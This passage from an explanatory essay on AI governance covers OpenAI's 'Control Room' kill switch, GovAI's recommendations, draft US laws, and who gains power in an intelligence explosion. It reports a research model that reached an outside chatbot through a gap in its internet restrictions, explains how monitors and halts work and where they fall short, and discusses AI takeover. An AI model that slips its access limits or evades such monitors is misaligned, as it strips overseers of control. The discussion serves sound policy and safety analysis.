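Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training that teaches it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it, such as monitors that read its output and rules about which files and websites it can use. Making more copies of the model leaves both kinds in place but gives the monitors much more to read. The cluster in the earlier memory example runs 7,200 copies, which together produce 288,000 tokens a second. A person reads about five or six tokens a second, so it would take more than 50,000 people, reading day and night, to keep up. Other AI systems therefore have to do most of the reading, which requires additional chips.

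In a software loop, the model keeps changing. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and r is 1.2, the results of a two-month safety test will apply to a model about two doublings behind the latest one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. The ideal is a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

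A new design could make existing safeguards useless. Language models often write out their reasoning in words before they answer, which monitors can read, but a brain-like system might keep no such record. Byrnes also expects developers to find it much harder to give such a system the motives they want. He recommends that researchers prepare safety methods and secure testing arrangements while the approach still looks unimportant. Because he expects the design to resemble the brain, researchers can already study brains for clues.

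Language models may be losing some of this advantage too. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has observed its models becoming harder to monitor as they become more capable. Gradual improvements could therefore leave a developer unable to follow a system's reasoning, even without a change of design.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

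In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system for stopping AI at work in the company's research, which it said could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room gives each job an identification number when a researcher starts it. Each time the job needs output from a model, the job sends this number to the software that runs the model, which checks whether the job may continue and refuses if there has been an order to stop. The delay arises because the software stores the results of recent checks for a short time to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

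Under this design, a job is shut down by giving it no more output, so stopping it doesn't depend on the job carrying out a shutdown instruction. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused, so a fault stops the work instead of leaving it unsupervised.

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September, without such a system in place, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. A monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The whole cluster of 7,200 copies, which produces 10 million tokens in 35 seconds, would have produced about 2.6 billion in that time if it had been involved.

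The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. Control Room doesn't shorten the time needed to notice a problem or agree that it is serious, and the confusion in September was partly about the decision to stop.

This kind of switch suits the software loop best, because AIs doing research can't do anything without producing output. It also covers extra copies used for research on OpenAI's machines. Copies that serve customers run on a separate system, which has its own way to shut models down. Control Room would presumably not stop a stage of training that needs no output from a model. It also can't reach another company's computers or a small team with a new algorithm.

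A longer halt slows a laboratory's progress. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. The company later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A laboratory in the middle of a software loop would lose even more, since 11 days might be worth several months of ordinary progress.

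### GovAI's recommendations and the draft law

GovAI published its recommendations on 28 September 2026, in the paper on automating AI research described earlier. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the researchers consider an explosion far from certain, but think there will be little time to act if one begins.

GovAI's first aim is to let governments see what is happening. It suggests placing auditors inside the leading companies and requiring the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. These figures would give early warning of a software loop. If companies also reported how they use their chips, the figures would show a sudden shift of computing power from customers to research. The figures would show an unexpected discovery only after someone at a company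 required to report had made it.

GovAI also proposes constraining an explosion through safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on capability growth, secure and isolated places for AI research, and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. Governments would prepare international agreements to slow progress if necessary, and tools to check that others were keeping them. Checking would be easiest for chips and data centres. Other proposals, such as emergency plans for AI-driven cyberattacks, disease outbreaks, unemployment and loss of control over AI, are meant for cases where some of these measures fail. Only these proposals would help much against a cheap design built by an unknown group, because they don't depend on finding the builder first.

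The draft SAFE AI Act would turn some of these ideas into American law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to directly address the pace of progress and recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the AI standards centre in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing leading models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release.

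Testing before internal use matters because a software loop could run for months without any release. The rival MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which might be too late. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems, and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently. The ban would apply to every route, but the government would have the same difficulty finding a small group that broke it.

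The effect of a speed limit on AI progress depends on what it measures. Suppose a law allowed the best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by at most two points a month, when the recent trend is about 14 points a year. A software loop that gained ten points a month would soon break the limit, and auditors could see it happening. A single discovery might add 20 points in one training run, and auditors would then learn of the breach only after the model existed. A company that moved its existing model onto ten times as many chips would not break the limit, because each copy's score would stay the same.

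Limits on what goes into development have the opposite weakness. Auditors can count chips before a training run starts, but they can't tell from the count whether a new idea has made each chip a hundred times more useful. To cover both cases, a government would need both kinds of limit, which the draft law permits.

| Measure | Simpler design | One discovery | Software loop | Existing hardware | Better and more chips |
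|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and data centres | Hardly | Partly | Slow it down | Yes | Yes |
| GovAI's auditors and reports | Only at covered companies | Only at covered companies | Yes | Yes, if they cover chip use | Partly |
| A limit on capability growth | Only at covered companies | After the jump | Yes | Only if it counts total output | Partly |
| The draft law's limits on inputs | Hardly | Hardly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
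| OpenAI's 35-second halt | No | Only once the model is at work | Yes | Yes, for research at OpenAI | No |

Timing is the draft law's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt AI work almost as soon as the law passed, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The software loop with r = 1.2 would make ten years of progress in about nine months. The bill is also only a discussion draft, and one of its three backers is a Republican, so it may change a great deal or never pass.

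Anthropic's proposal would leave the government less power to intervene. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. It could do so only if there were a near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Rapid progress alone would not be enough. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they would also make the law poorly suited to stopping an intelligence explosion whose dangers were still months away.

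### Who gains power

Even if a government keeps every AI system under human control, it still faces the question of which humans control them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by the AI itself. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought compare how their three kinds of intelligence explosion would distribute power.

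| Explosion | Who would control it | Countries most likely involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | The United States | Potentially very high |
| AI-technology | The same owners, with some influence for companies that make chips and chip equipment | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Lower |
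| Full-stack | Those owners and companies, plus much of mining, construction and energy | The United States and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

The reasoning is that an explosion spreads power among those whose cooperation it needs. A laboratory with enough chips could run a software explosion without asking anyone for more. To get better chips, it would need suppliers in several countries, any of which could delay it or demand something in return. A full-stack explosion would also favour countries that can build quickly, and Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian countries may generally be able to build faster.

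A software explosion could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and AI then makes the leader's progress ten times as fast. By the time the second laboratory reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The second would then speed up too, so the gap might eventually close if software reached its limits. Until then, the leader could use its advantage to obtain more chips or influence. GovAI warns that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke conflict between countries.

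Power could also shift partway through a takeoff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and the loops that depend on new chips and factories start slowly afterwards. A single American company might lead in the early months but need help from many countries to go further. Those countries could bargain, unless the company had already gained enough power to ignore them.

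Forethought's comparison doesn't cover a cheap, simple design. If the design spread early, tens of thousands of groups might have it, and no owner of chips or factories could control them. If one group kept it secret, that group might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Byrnes thinks it will be hard to avoid a single AI that could crush or take over all its competitors. A far more capable AI would find many opportunities that weaker ones had missed, such as profitable trades and poorly secured computers, and the first AI to take them would become even stronger. He doubts that releasing weaker versions first would help much, because each large step in ability would open up new opportunities.

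### Restricting access instead of intelligence

Most of these proposals try to slow the growth of AI's abilities, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for explicit limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman has said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. According to NDTV Profit, the company suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

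Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, could reveal a sudden improvement in a language model before the improvement showed up in the tasks the model could complete. It would probably be a poor measure of a system that learned in another way. A person can start a company without being especially good at guessing the next word on a random web page, and Byrnes's brain-like AI might be able to do the same.

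Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that governments and companies should concentrate on what an AI can do and what it can find out. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, describes an AI's effect on the world as

IKC + KC + C = C × (IK + K + 1)

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the AI has the access and permission to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. If K is 0.5 and C is 0.2, doubling intelligence from 0.5 to 1 raises the total from 0.35 to 0.4. Halving control then cuts it to 0.2.

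Luuk's formula gives this result because he chose to multiply everything else by control, so the arithmetic illustrates his view without supporting it. He also ran simulations in which an AI searches for discoveries by testing ideas. A more intelligent AI is more likely to pick a good idea, but each test takes the same time regardless of intelligence. An AI that always picks the best available idea can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one that picks it a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses at random.

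Delays and permissions made a large difference in the simulations. Even the perfect chooser took about 95 times as long with physical tests as with digital ones. With digital tests, a superintelligent AI finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten steps needed slow authorisation. However, the tenfold ceiling follows from the model's assumption that a more intelligent AI can't invent quicker tests or learn more from each one, which is much of what a good scientist does.

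Luuk accepts that these protections are weaker for purely digital work, and the software loop is mostly digital. His approach could still apply to it, because an AI without permission to start a training run can't complete a turn of the loop by itself. If a person had to approve each run and took a month to check it, each turn would last at least a month. In the earlier example with r = 2, that minimum delayed a millionfold gain by less than ten months. The person checking would therefore need the power to refuse a run, and the willingness to use it while competitors continued.

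Unlike chip limits, restrictions on access can work whatever made the AI capable. The owner of a brain-like system could keep it off the internet just as the owner of a language model could. But the owner has to choose to do so, or a government has to know whom to compel. If tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, some would probably place no restrictions on its access.
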